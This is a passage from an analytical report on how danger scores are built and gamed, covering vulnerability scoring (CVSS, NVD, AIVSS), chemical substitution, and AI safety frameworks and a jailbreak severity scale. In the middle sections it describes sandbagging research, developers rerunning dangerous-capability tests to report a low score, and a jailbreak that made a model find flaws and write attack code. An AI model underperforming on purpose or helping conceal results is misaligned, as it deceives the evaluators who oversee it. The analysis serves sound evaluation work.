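One model therefore scores at least as high as another under every such set of weights if it does at least as well on C, on M + C and on L + M + C. If it does worse on any of the three, at least one of these sets of weights gives it a lower score. The table applies this test to three more imaginary models.

| Model | L | M | C | M + C | L + M + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
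| D | 40% | 50% | 30% | 80% | 120% |
| E | 60% | 30% | 20% | 50% | 110% |
| F | 90% | 40% | 10% | 50% | 140% |

D ranks above E whatever the weights, even though E is better at low-danger tasks. F has the highest total but the lowest success rate on critical tasks, so its position depends on the weights and a ranking should leave it open.

The test can leave many pairs undecided, particularly when there are many levels, but it still narrows what the panel has to agree on. For Models A and B, the panel needs to settle only whether the weight for critical tasks is above or below 3. A member who says 10 and one who says 10,000 both rank B as more dangerous.

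## How do people change their behaviour once a score decides something?

A panel could agree on every weight and still produce a poor score, because people respond to being scored. If a grade decides whether a product passes inspection or a project gets funded, somebody gains from a better grade. Errors caused by incentives are harder to prove than honest disagreements, because a scorer with a motive and an honest scorer with better information may give the same answer.

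### Companies that score their own flaws

Software companies often score the flaws in their own products. The CVE programme lets approved organisations publish and score flaws, and there were 458 such organisations by mid-2025, according to *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026). A low score spares a company some embarrassment and urgent repair work. We might therefore expect vendors to score their flaws lower than the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) does, since it has no products to protect.

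In *Contextual CVSS Scoring Accounting for Vulnerability Batches*, Miranda, Coutinho and colleagues (2025) counted how often each organisation scored a flaw higher or lower than NVD did. The table shows some of their counts as percentages.

| Scorer | Business | Flaws with both scores | Scored lower than NVD | Scored higher than NVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Makes network equipment | 1,488 | 28% | 16% |
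| IBM | Makes software and computers | 1,002 | 40% | 16% |
| EMC | Makes data storage | 741 | 42% | 25% |
| Red Hat | Makes a version of Linux | 735 | 46% | 15% |
| Siemens | Makes industrial equipment | 308 | 26% | 17% |
| VulDB | Runs a vulnerability database | 2,659 | 95% | 2% |
| Patchstack | Sells protection for websites | 2,135 | 38% | 52% |
| Wordfence | Sells protection for websites | 1,056 | 13% | 41% |

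The five vendors together scored lower than NVD on 36% of their flaws and higher on 17%. Self-interest could explain this, but so could differences in judgement. VulDB doesn't make the software it scores, yet it scored lower than NVD almost every time. Wordfence and Patchstack, which sell protection and so could profit from alarm, scored higher more often than lower. But Zhang and colleagues found that Wordfence and NVD disagreed most often about user interaction, one of the questions that divided the analysts in the study by Wunder and colleagues.

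The less suspicious explanation is that a vendor knows how its product uses the faulty code, while NVD's analysts score the worst case when they lack details. NVD gave the maximum score of 10 to Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The company Wibu scored the same flaw at 9.5 in one of its products and 8.6 in another, where an attacker would first need a valid certificate. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Tenable Network Security, Inc. as of 08/27/2025* (2025) reports that NVD agreed with 86.3% of Tenable's answers, but for one flaw it changed the attack vector from "local" to "network" because its analyst didn't have enough information.

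Miranda and colleagues favour this explanation and write that NVD tends to "overrate" flaws that affect only Siemens products. Five of the eight authors work for Siemens. They may well be right, but by writing "overrate" they assume that the vendor's score is correct. Open Source Security's *broken vulnerability severities* (2020), a blog analysis with no such connection to Siemens, also found that NVD generally gave higher scores than Red Hat, and attributed the difference to NVD's caution and Red Hat's knowledge of its own products.

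Zhang and colleagues' results agree with the table. When vendors disagree with NVD, they tend to score roughly 0.3 points lower. The paper reports that they score about 1.2 points higher, which seems to contradict this, but that figure comes from a statistical model that compares vendors with a baseline about 1.5 points below NVD.

Zhang and colleagues also asked NVD, six other scoring organisations and seven further experts why scores differ, and grouped the answers into eight causes. Thin descriptions and unequal access to information came up most often in their examples. Financial stakes weren't among the eight, but that is weak evidence that they don't matter, since few companies would admit to skewing their scores. A better test would be whether a vendor's scores dropped after customers started penalising it for high ones.

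Such tests need a second scorer, and second scores are becoming rarer. Zhang and colleagues report that the share of organisations that typically disagree with NVD fell from 48% to 16% after January 2025, but they counted any flaw that NVD hadn't scored as agreement. The drop may therefore partly reflect real improvement, helped by fuller descriptions, and partly a decline in second scores. NIST's 2026 decision to stop routinely providing second scores could make agreement look even better.

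AI developers also score their own products. Anthropic's system card, for example, reports the company's tests of its own models. This self-scoring is documented, but the claim that a developer has skewed a danger score is inferred from the incentive Koessler and colleagues warned about.

There is better evidence from scores that developers want to raise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, before releasing Llama 4. Private testing like this lets a developer publish only its most favourable result, which for a danger score would be the lowest.

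An NVD analyst who lacks information assumes the worst and gives a higher score. In AI testing, ignorance lowers the danger score, because an outside tester who doesn't know how to get the best out of a model will see it fail more tasks. A developer could therefore get a reassuring result just by making little effort to bring out the model's abilities.

### A flaw that went from 9.1 to 3.4

Outside scorers can get a score badly wrong even when they have no stake in the product. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with more than twenty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, objected to outside ratings in *NVD makes up vulnerability severity levels* (2023) and described a worse case in *CVSS is dead to us* (January 2025).

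The curl team labels each flaw low, medium, high or critical instead of using CVSS, based on what it knows about the code and how people use it. In late 2024 it disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-11053, which it rated low because an attack required unusual circumstances. CISA, which fills in missing CVSS scores, gave the flaw 9.1, which is critical. The team hadn't announced a critical flaw since 2013.

Stenberg asked CISA to lower the score to at least 5.3, the figure he could get from a CVSS calculator. Within ninety minutes CISA changed it to 3.4, without explaining either number. The new score moved the flaw from the critical band to the low one, although the flaw itself had not changed.

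This case is a good reason not to assume that an outsider's score is more accurate. It doesn't show that CISA had any reason to exaggerate. Stenberg blames a small staff that has to score a huge range of products it doesn't know well. If anyone had a stake, it was curl, which has to answer worried users after an alarming score and pays people who report flaws according to severity, so a lower rating can save it money. Still, CISA quickly backed down, which suggests that curl's rating was about right.

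The curl security team discussed attaching made-up CVSS scores to curl's flaws to stop outsiders from adding worse ones. It decided against this because it would be "close to lying". A less scrupulous team might have done it, and its made-up scores would have looked like any others.

### Do bug bounties push severity up?

Many companies pay a bounty to people who report security flaws to them. When the payment depends on severity, the person reporting the flaw wants a high rating and the company can save money with a low one.

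*Vulnerability Severity Scoring and Bounties* (Munaiah and Meneely, 2016) compared CVSS scores with the bounties paid for 703 flaws in 24 products. The rank correlation was only 0.34, and CVSS was more likely to underestimate a bounty than to overestimate it. A related poster, *On the Disconnect between CVSS Scores and Vulnerability Bounties*, found a correlation of 0.28 across 851 flaws in 28 products. It also found that 22 of the 34 criteria companies used to set bounties don't appear explicitly in CVSS. For instance, the bounty rules were more explicit about whether an attacker could run their own code.

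Neither comparison tests whether scores are inflated, though the results are sometimes relevant to complaints that they are. Only the maintainers decided what a flaw was worth, and the weak correlation suggests, if anything, that arguing for a higher CVSS score was a poor way to get a bigger payment from these companies.

Zhang and colleagues found that organisations that run bounty programmes had about 2.2 times the odds of disagreeing with NVD about damage to data, and 5.3 times the odds of disagreeing about whether an attack would shut a system down. The researchers suggest that people may exaggerate the damage to qualify for a reward, but only as a "plausible explanation".

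It's a guess, and their other results give it little support. Those odds show how often the scorers disagreed, not who scored higher. When Zhang and colleagues modelled the size and direction of the gap in total scores, being a bounty provider made no significant difference. Their data included only four bounty providers. To find out whether bounties inflate severity, researchers could compare the ratings people request with the ratings they eventually get, or compare ratings for the same product before and after its maker began paying bounties.

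### Passing at 3.9 and failing at 4.0

A fixed cut-off gives people a reason to care about very small differences in score. Businesses that handle card payments must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's security rules, which require a scan of their internet-facing systems at least every three months. To pass, an external scan generally must find no flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0 or higher. According to the scanning company Praetorian's *PCI ASV CVSS Scoring Engine and Pass/Fail Gate*, one failing flaw fails the whole scan.

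Suppose a flaw lets anyone with an ordinary account read a small amount of protected data over the network. It scores 4.3 under CVSS 3.1, and the business fails. If the analyst decides that a victim would first have to click on something, the score drops to 3.5 and the business passes. Experienced analysts often misjudge whether a victim has to act, so it would be very hard to tell a deliberate error in the business's favour from an honest one.

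The payment rules limit this temptation. Praetorian explains that the scanning company must use NVD's score if one exists and may calculate its own only as a last resort. This protects against a scanning company that wants to please its customer, but the protection weakens if NVD scores fewer flaws. Holloway and Bloomfield's *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS* describes a softer rule for scans inside the business's own network, where the business deals with flaws according to the risk it has assigned to them. This lets the business use what it knows about its own systems, but also gives it much more room to rate its flaws too leniently.

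If people lowered scores to pass a scan, we'd expect too many flaws scored just below 4.0 and too few just above it. The rule gives them a reason to do this but doesn't show that they do. A cluster of scores at 3.7 or 3.9 wouldn't prove it either, because the CVSS formula produces some scores far more often than others. Researchers would need to compare the scores of flaws that affect a scan result with the scores of similar flaws that don't.

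There is some evidence that alerts change what users do. Many security scanners raise an alarm for any flaw above a chosen CVSS score, and Stenberg has heard of users whose contracts require them to deal with the alarms within a set number of days. He also describes users deleting parts of their operating systems to stop the alarms. These are a maintainer's anecdotes, so they don't establish how common the behaviour is, but they show how someone can clear a scanner's alarms while making a computer work less well. BOD 26-04 does not hold US federal agencies to this kind of cut-off.

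### A threshold in defence law

American weapons programmes have faced a similar threshold at Milestone B, when officials decide whether a major programme may begin full development. The U.S. Code (2010) required the responsible official to certify that the technology "has been demonstrated in a relevant environment", roughly technology readiness level 6. The official had to base this on an independent review by the Pentagon's research and engineering office. FindLaw's text of the law from January 2024 still required certification and an independent review.

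The current U.S. Code is less strict. The official now has to confirm that certain factors "were considered", including a demonstration in a relevant environment, so a programme could apparently go ahead without the demonstration as long as someone had considered it.

A strict rule gives managers a reason to describe a laboratory as a relevant environment or a rough model as a prototype. The softer rule reduces that temptation but also makes it easier to start a programme with immature technology, which the GAO and NASA studies associated with long delays. The independent review was a sensible response to the temptation to exaggerate, but it doesn't show that managers had been doing so. The evidence for inflated claims here is weak, and GAO's figures add little because they rely on the managers' own ratings.

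The idea that AI developers will arrange results to fall just below a danger threshold is an inference, but a similar case involving AI hardware is documented. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. This was legal, and it shows that a company will readily design a product around a published number.

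A developer could also deliberately lower a model's test result. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) prompted two leading models to do worse on questions about dangerous capabilities while maintaining their performance on harmless ones. The study doesn't show that any developer has done this to pass a test.

A developer wouldn't need to tamper with the model to get a lower score, because it could rerun the test. For example, a rule might require extra safeguards if a model completes at least 50 of 100 dangerous tasks. A model with a true success rate of 52% would score below 50 in about 31% of runs, if the tasks are independent. A developer that ran the test three times would have about a 67% chance of getting at least one score below 50, and could report only that run without publishing a false number. The rule could prevent this by fixing the number of runs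 in advance and requiring the developer to report them all.

### Replacing one bisphenol with another

People can also improve a score by switching to something that nobody has scored. Manufacturers have used the chemical bisphenol A (BPA) in hard plastics, food-can linings and the coating on till receipts. It can imitate the hormone oestrogen, and worries about its effects led regulators to restrict it and shoppers to look for products labelled "BPA-free". Many manufacturers switched to closely related chemicals such as bisphenol S and bisphenol F, which scientists had studied much less.

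*Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) reviewed 32 studies of these two BPA substitutes and found that both had hormonal effects similar to BPA's, with potency generally in the same range. Most of the studies used cells in a laboratory, so they don't show how much harm the substitutes cause in people, and a substitute could still be somewhat safer than BPA. But shoppers who bought a BPA-free bottle to avoid hormone-like chemicals may not have avoided them.

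A manufacturer could truthfully report that it had removed BPA, and its product would look better under any scheme that treated a lack of evidence as a lack of hazard. The EPA's separate cancer measures have the same weakness.

One remedy is to regulate the whole family of chemicals. The European Union partly did this in December 2024, when it banned BPA in most materials that touch food and extended the restrictions to other bisphenols it classifies as hazardous. A wider rule makes it harder to swap one chemical for a similar one. It may also discourage companies from switching to a related chemical that is safer, so regulators need some way to make exceptions.

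The inferred equivalent for AI is that dangerous capability moves to tasks outside the test, or remains there after a developer has dealt with the tasks inside it. In a danger-weighted score, any task that the evaluators left out has a weight of zero. Suppose a test covers only one family of toxins. A developer could remove that family from the training data and get a much better score, while the model remained just as helpful with a different toxin. A fair-minded developer might do this without noticing, because it uses the test to decide where to look.

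Evaluators could keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly. They could also test a few tasks similar to each dangerous one, so that a sudden drop in score on only one of them would look suspicious. Neither measure helps with a kind of harm that nobody has thought to include.

### Do strict rules drive away defensive research?

A danger grade can also discourage useful work. One possible example is the US list of select agents, which includes the anthrax bacterium. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* traces the list to a 1996 law that required the government to create it and control transfers of the agents. After somebody sent anthrax spores through the US mail in 2001, Congress passed two more laws that tightened the rules, partly by restricting who could have access to the agents.

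Scientists who study these microbes also develop the vaccines and treatments. The microbiologists Casadevall and Relman warned that the rules might hinder this research and leave society more vulnerable to the diseases on the list, according to *Pathogen Security*.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and Casman (2010) looked for this effect in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States*. They compared published papers on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, from before and after the rules changed. As a control, they used research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that isn't on the list.

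After 2002, scientists published more papers on the two select agents each year, more people took part in the research, and more institutions worked together. But authors also joined and left the field at a faster rate, which didn't happen with *Klebsiella*. The largest change was a two- to fivefold increase in the amount of US research funding spent per paper.

It's hard to tell how much of that increase the rules caused. The anthrax letters led to both the new laws and a lot of new research money at about the same time. The money could explain why output rose despite the rules. It could also explain some of the fall in papers per dollar, because new laboratories are expensive and take years to produce results. A comparison with *Klebsiella* research can't remove this problem, because that field didn't get the same surge of biodefence money. Papers are also an imperfect measure, because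 a million dollars spent on development may produce one paper and a very useful vaccine.

The results therefore count against the simplest version of the warning, that strict rules would empty the field of scientists, but they're compatible with a milder version, that the rules made each piece of research slower and more expensive. Dias and colleagues couldn't observe the scientists who would have entered the field if the rules hadn't changed.

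Some deterrence is already documented in AI research, though it comes from companies' terms of use rather than danger scores. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how the threat of losing an account or facing legal action discourages outsiders from testing models for safety problems. It calls on companies to promise not to punish good-faith research. Its evidence shows that researchers have reason to hold back, but doesn't measure how much research has been lost.

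A high danger score could discourage defensive work, though this is an inference. A high score can lead a developer to block a whole group of tasks, and defenders often need a model for the same tasks as attackers. For example, someone protecting a hospital's network may want a model to find the flaws in it. Anthropic relaxes some blocks for vetted users to help people like this, but an unpaid maintainer of a small software project may never apply. Researchers could measure the effect by recording how much defensive work people do with a model before and after a block, ideally alongside a similar field where the rules and funding stay the same.

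## How do existing AI danger scales borrow from these systems?

AI developers already use danger grades to decide what safeguards a model needs, which requests to block and how urgently to fix a weakness. These grades draw heavily on systems from biosafety and software security, and they have some of the same flaws.

### Safety levels and capability thresholds

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy and modelled them loosely on biosafety levels. A Level 1 model posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe. A Level 2 model showed early signs of dangerous capabilities, but was either too unreliable to be much use or offered little that people couldn't find with a search engine. A Level 3 model substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or could act on its own to a limited degree. Anthropic put off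 defining the higher levels until models came closer to them.

Until October 2024, Anthropic used one number to describe both how dangerous a model was and what precautions it needed. It then separated the two, using "capability thresholds" for what a model could do and safety levels for sets of safeguards, such as protection against theft of the model. WHO also stopped using matching numbers for microbes and laboratories, because people assumed that one number determined the other. The separation let Anthropic add safeguards before it was sure they were necessary. In May 2025 it applied Level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

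The Anthropic policy that took effect in February 2026 kept thresholds for particular capabilities, including help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but it no longer commits the company to pausing development whenever its safeguards fall short. This change took the policy further from its biosafety model, in which a laboratory without the required containment isn't supposed to do the work.

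The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, which apply separately to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A Critical model could open new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, sets "critical capability levels" for a similar list of fields. To choose these levels, the company identified the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm and determined the minimum capability each would require. The 2018 biodefence study similarly looked for the obstacles that held each capability back.

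Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind adds up a model's ratings across fields, so neither has to say how many points of cyber capability equal one point of biological capability. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, gave each model an overall rating equal to its highest rating in any field. The GHS uses the same rule for the symbol on a chemical label.

Setting each threshold still requires some comparison between fields. OpenAI's 2025 version defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If 2,000 victims and $200 billion in damage are equally good reasons to act, each victim counts as much as $100 million. OpenAI may not have intended that exchange rate, but any common threshold for deaths and money implies one.

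These thresholds suit a decision with only a few possible outcomes, such as whether to release a model. They are less useful for tracking progress, since a model just below High gets the same result as one far below it. They also rely on words such as "meaningful" and "substantially", which two careful assessors could interpret differently. Developers usually make the final judgement about their own models, and they have a reason to prefer the lower level.

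### An argument over one jailbreak

A more detailed scale grew out of a dispute in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public model that preceded Fable 5.1, and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. It had learned that Amazon researchers had used a **jailbreak**, a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, to get Fable to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code that demonstrated an attack.

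Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the United States had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor. It reports that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight of the other models tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the finding had taken its product off the market. A few days before the controls ended, CNAS described the jailbreak's severity as still contested.

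The two sides had no agreed scale for settling the argument. Anthropic points out that developers couldn't tell which jailbreaks others expected them to fix first, and governments had no standard for when to intervene. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving trusted organisations access to its strongest models for cyber defence.

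### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026. Like CVSS, it grades individual weaknesses rather than whole systems. Scorers rate each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What the scorer decides | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
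| Breadth | How many different attack tasks it works for | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many kinds of task or target |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI models it takes to produce a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or only a trusted reporter knows it | It is already public |

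The scorer then works out the level in four steps:

1. Rate capability gain from 0 to 4. If it is 0, stop, and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.
2. Rate the other three axes.
3. Add up the four ratings and convert the total to a provisional level from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical).
4. Raise the level if the total seems to underestimate the real risk. The scorer may not lower it.

The scheme closely resembles CVSS. Both combine what an attacker gains with how easily the attacker can gain it, and both use the same five names for their bands, from None to Critical. The stop rule also has a counterpart in CVSS, where a flaw that does no damage scores zero however easy it is to exploit. However, CVSS includes few facts about the attacker's alternatives, while capability gain depends entirely on them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* examines the history of CVSS, EPSS and SSVC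 for lessons about scoring jailbreaks.

### Does it make sense to add the four ratings?

Adding ordinal ratings usually has no clear meaning, as critics of CVSS have argued. But Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each several times more serious than the one below. The levels can therefore be read as logarithms of severity, and adding them would then be the same as multiplying the severities they stand for.

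Multiplying breadth by discoverability is reasonable. If one jailbreak works for ten times as many kinds of attack as another, and ten times as many people can obtain it, its expected harm should be roughly a hundred times as great. On a scale where each point means a tenfold increase, it would score one point higher on each factor, so its total would be two points higher, which correctly represents a factor of 100.

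For this to work, a point has to stand for the same multiple on every axis. If every point means a threefold increase, a jailbreak rated 4, 1, 1 and 2 is as serious as one rated 2, 2, 2 and 2, and both total 8. But if a point of breadth meant a tenfold increase, the second would be about 3.3 times as serious as the first, with the same total. CVSS has a similar problem when it gives three unrelated obstacles the same constant of 0.62.

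A breadth of zero means that the jailbreak works on a single flaw, which fits the logarithmic reading because the logarithm of 1 is 0. A capability gain of zero doesn't fit it, because it means the attacker gains nothing, and zero has no logarithm. Without the stop rule, a useless jailbreak that was broad, easy and public could therefore get a high total from the other three axes.

Some jailbreaks may also lose points twice for being unreliable. If only a few of the model's outputs work, an attacker needs expertise to pick them out, so the scorer lowers the rating for capability gain. If the attacker has to try many times, the scorer also lowers the rating for ease of weaponization. Anthropic tries to keep the two ratings separate by basing the first on expertise in cybersecurity and the second on expertise with AI models. Two scorers could still disagree about which rating to lower for an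 unreliable jailbreak.

Anthropic describes the draft scale as "logarithmic in spirit", which is fair because its points don't yet stand for measured quantities. The sum of the points can reasonably rank jailbreaks, but it can't show that one is eight times as bad as another. Even if each point meant a doubling and each level covered three points, one jailbreak could be four times as bad as another at the same level.

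Levels still can't be added across jailbreaks, and an attacker might be able to combine two mild ones into something much worse. The draft leaves such cases to judgement, listing a dangerous combination as one of the accepted reasons to raise a level.

### Discretion that works in one direction

The other reasons for raising a level include a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon and an output severe enough on its own to require a response. For example, a narrow, unreliable jailbreak might still reveal a critical new flaw in widely used software. Engineers' old method of multiplying ratings had a similar safeguard for the most severe faults.

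Allowing scorers only to raise a level makes it harder for a developer to downplay an embarrassing result. It also makes scores more likely to err on the high side, because a scorer can raise a total that seems too low but has to find a mistake in the original ratings to reduce one that seems too high. That bias may be right for serious attacks, but a company with a long list of overrated jailbreaks may be slower to reach the important ones.

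The rule also makes disputes over the original ratings matter more, especially disputes over capability gain. In the June dispute, Anthropic mainly argued that other models could do what the jailbroken Fable had done. Under the draft, accepting that argument would put capability gain at or near zero, and a zero would end the scoring. A developer scoring its own model would therefore have good reason to search hard for other tools that can match it. The stop rule is still sensible, and Anthropic drafted the scale with Amazon, whose researchers had found the jailbreak.

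Independent scorers would help. Anthropic already collects reports of possible jailbreaks through HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes. Scorers from several companies and the government could rate the same reports separately, then compare their totals and their answers on each axis. In the CVSS experiments, comparing answers on each axis revealed disagreements that the final scores had hidden.

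### When public tools catch up

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. In its example, a jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would be rated severe. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, capability gain would be zero because every scanner already detects it, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

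Log4Shell keeps its CVSS base score of 10 because the damage it could do to an unprotected system hasn't changed. CVSS measures the severity of the flaw, whereas capability gain measures how much the model helps an attacker. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a jailbreak counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available, or materially reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task.

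A CJS level therefore needs a date. An old rating may be far too high, much as an old EPSS score may no longer reflect the chance of an attack. Keeping track of what other tools can do is also difficult when developers release new models every few months, and a tool that a few skilled criminals use may not be available to anyone else.

A more serious problem arises when the other tools are also dangerous AI models. Suppose five developers release models that can all find the same kind of hidden flaw once jailbroken. Each jailbreak gets a rating near zero because it adds almost nothing to what the other four make possible. Yet attackers are better off than they were before any of the five models existed, and none of the ratings reflects that change.

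Anthropic has a good argument for using current tools as the baseline anyway. If many models can already find a flaw, blocking one of them hardly slows attackers down, but it stops defenders from using that model to find and fix the flaw. This reasoning makes sense for a company deciding how to respond to one jailbreak, but less sense for somebody who wants to know how dangerous AI has become overall.

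OpenAI's 2025 framework uses a fixed baseline instead. A model reaches its High level for biology if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Later AI models can't raise that baseline, so the results reflect progress across the whole industry. But a model can reach High by offering help that people can now get from many other sources, in which case restricting it might achieve little.

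Anthropic also uses a moving baseline when it sorts requests to Fable 5 into four classes:

| Class | Example | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Making ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
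| Benign | Fixing a known flaw | Allow |

The classes depend on how much each activity helps attackers compared with defenders. Searching for a software flaw is high-risk if other widely available models can't find it, and low-risk if they can. The same request could therefore move to a lower-risk class when a competitor releases a better model, much as a pathogen could move to a lower risk group when somebody develops a vaccine.

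### OWASP's scores for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has built an AI scoring system called AIVSS on top of CVSS. Version 0.8 starts with a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to the powers of the AI agent that contains the flaw. OWASP reasons that a flaw that exposes a database is already serious in a passive reporting tool, but more dangerous in an autonomous agent, which might also read the data and email it to a competitor.

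The scorer rates the agent on ten factors, each of which gets 0, 0.5 or 1. They include whether the agent can act without human approval, what tools it controls, whether it remembers earlier sessions and whether it can modify itself. The score then comes from two equations:

Increase = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + increase) × mitigation factor

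The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if working attack code exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The threat multiplier defaults to 0.97 and the mitigation factor to 1.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goals of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the factor total is 6.5. The increase is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, which raises the score to 7.1 and moves the flaw from Low to High. The table shows five of the ten worked examples.

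| Example | CVSS score | Factor total | AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of the agent's tools | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Impersonation with a faked identity | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Failures that spread between agents | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Missing activity logs | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Gradual change of the agent's goals | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The AIVSS formula clusters scores near the top of the scale. Across the ten examples, CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and AIVSS scores from 7.1 to 10.0. CVSS rates three of the flaws Critical, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and the other three High. CVSS already gave high scores to many flaws that attackers never exploited, so this clustering makes it even harder to decide what to fix first.

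The score can also depend more on the agent than on the flaw. If the scorer applied the formula as written, a harmless bug with a CVSS score of 0 would get an AIVSS score of 6.3 in an agent with a factor total of 6.5. The equations have no equivalent of the CJS scale's stop rule. The factors still help identify useful repairs, though. OWASP advises limiting the agent's powers when most of the score comes from the increase. Reducing the factor total in the goal-changing example from 6.5 to 2 would lower its score from 7.1 to 3.6.

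The mitigation factor has the largest effect on the severity bands. Strong protections cut the maximum score of 10 to 6.7, so no flaw behind them can be rated High or Critical. Partial protections cut it to 8.3, which rules out Critical. A team that needs approval to release an agent could therefore gain more by arguing that its protections are strong than by fixing several flaws. OWASP guards against this by assuming weak protections unless the scorer can demonstrate that better ones work.

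OWASP tells users not to average AIVSS scores and to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equivalent, because the distances between scores have no fixed meaning. But the AIVSS formula subtracts the CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the difference, which makes sense only if distances on the CVSS scale do have a fixed meaning. The formula also weights its ten factors equally, so controlling an agent through ordinary language adds as much to the score as letting the agent rewrite its own code.

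The extra factors in AIVSS swap only one pair in the ranking of the ten worked examples, the faked identity and the spreading failures, although OWASP expects that the factors can reorder findings significantly. OWASP also lists its ten risks in the order of severity its experts chose. AIVSS scores have a rank correlation of about 0.75 with that order, compared with 0.71 for the plain CVSS scores. A difference that small among ten invented scenarios is no evidence that the extra factors improve the ranking.

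That comparison doesn't test whether AIVSS predicts harm, since the experts may have ranked the risks badly. OWASP calls the 0.67 value for strong protections provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their protections work. It is also developing an SSVC decision tree for AI agents to help users get from a severity band to a specific action.

### Scoring AI tools for biology

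Biological design tools are AI systems that help scientists design or modify proteins, viruses and other biological material. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) treats them as a different kind of threat from language models. A tool that speeds up vaccine research could also help someone develop a new pathogen or get around an existing treatment, so a score based only on what the tool can do won't separate good uses from bad ones.

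The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, created an index to compare AI biological tools. It sorted 57 tools into colour bands, with 13 in Red and 15 in Amber. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* builds on that work. Like biosafety risk groups, the bands grade named items, and they share some of the same limits. Developers can release a much more capable version of a tool under the same name, and two tools in Red may differ greatly in how much harm they could enable.

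RAND's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* scores the risk of using AI to modify selected capabilities of viruses. It starts from what somebody might do, which makes it closer to the 2018 biodefence study than to a list of pathogens. This helps when one tool has many uses, because a single grade for the tool would have to reflect either its worst use or some average of them all. Similarly, a single biosafety level for HIV would be wrong for much of the work that laboratories do with the virus.

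Scorers also need to agree on what counts as a dangerous change. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that US agencies adopt defined criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research, so that reviewers don't each have to interpret the government's general definition. RAND hopes the criteria will help human experts and AI systems review proposals. Researchers could test this by giving the same proposals to several panels, with and without the criteria, and comparing their decisions.

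## Where does the comparison with AI capabilities break down?

AI capabilities differ from software flaws, chemicals and microbes in four ways that matter for scoring. People can combine several capabilities in one project. There is almost no record of the disasters that a danger score should predict. A model's measured ability changes with how people test it. The harm from an ability depends on access, safeguards and how defenders use the same ability. The older fields have milder versions of some of these problems.

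### Three steps in one project

Suppose a harmful project has three steps, and an attacker relies on an AI model for all of them. The table compares two imaginary models.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Score with equal weights | Chance of completing all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.081 |
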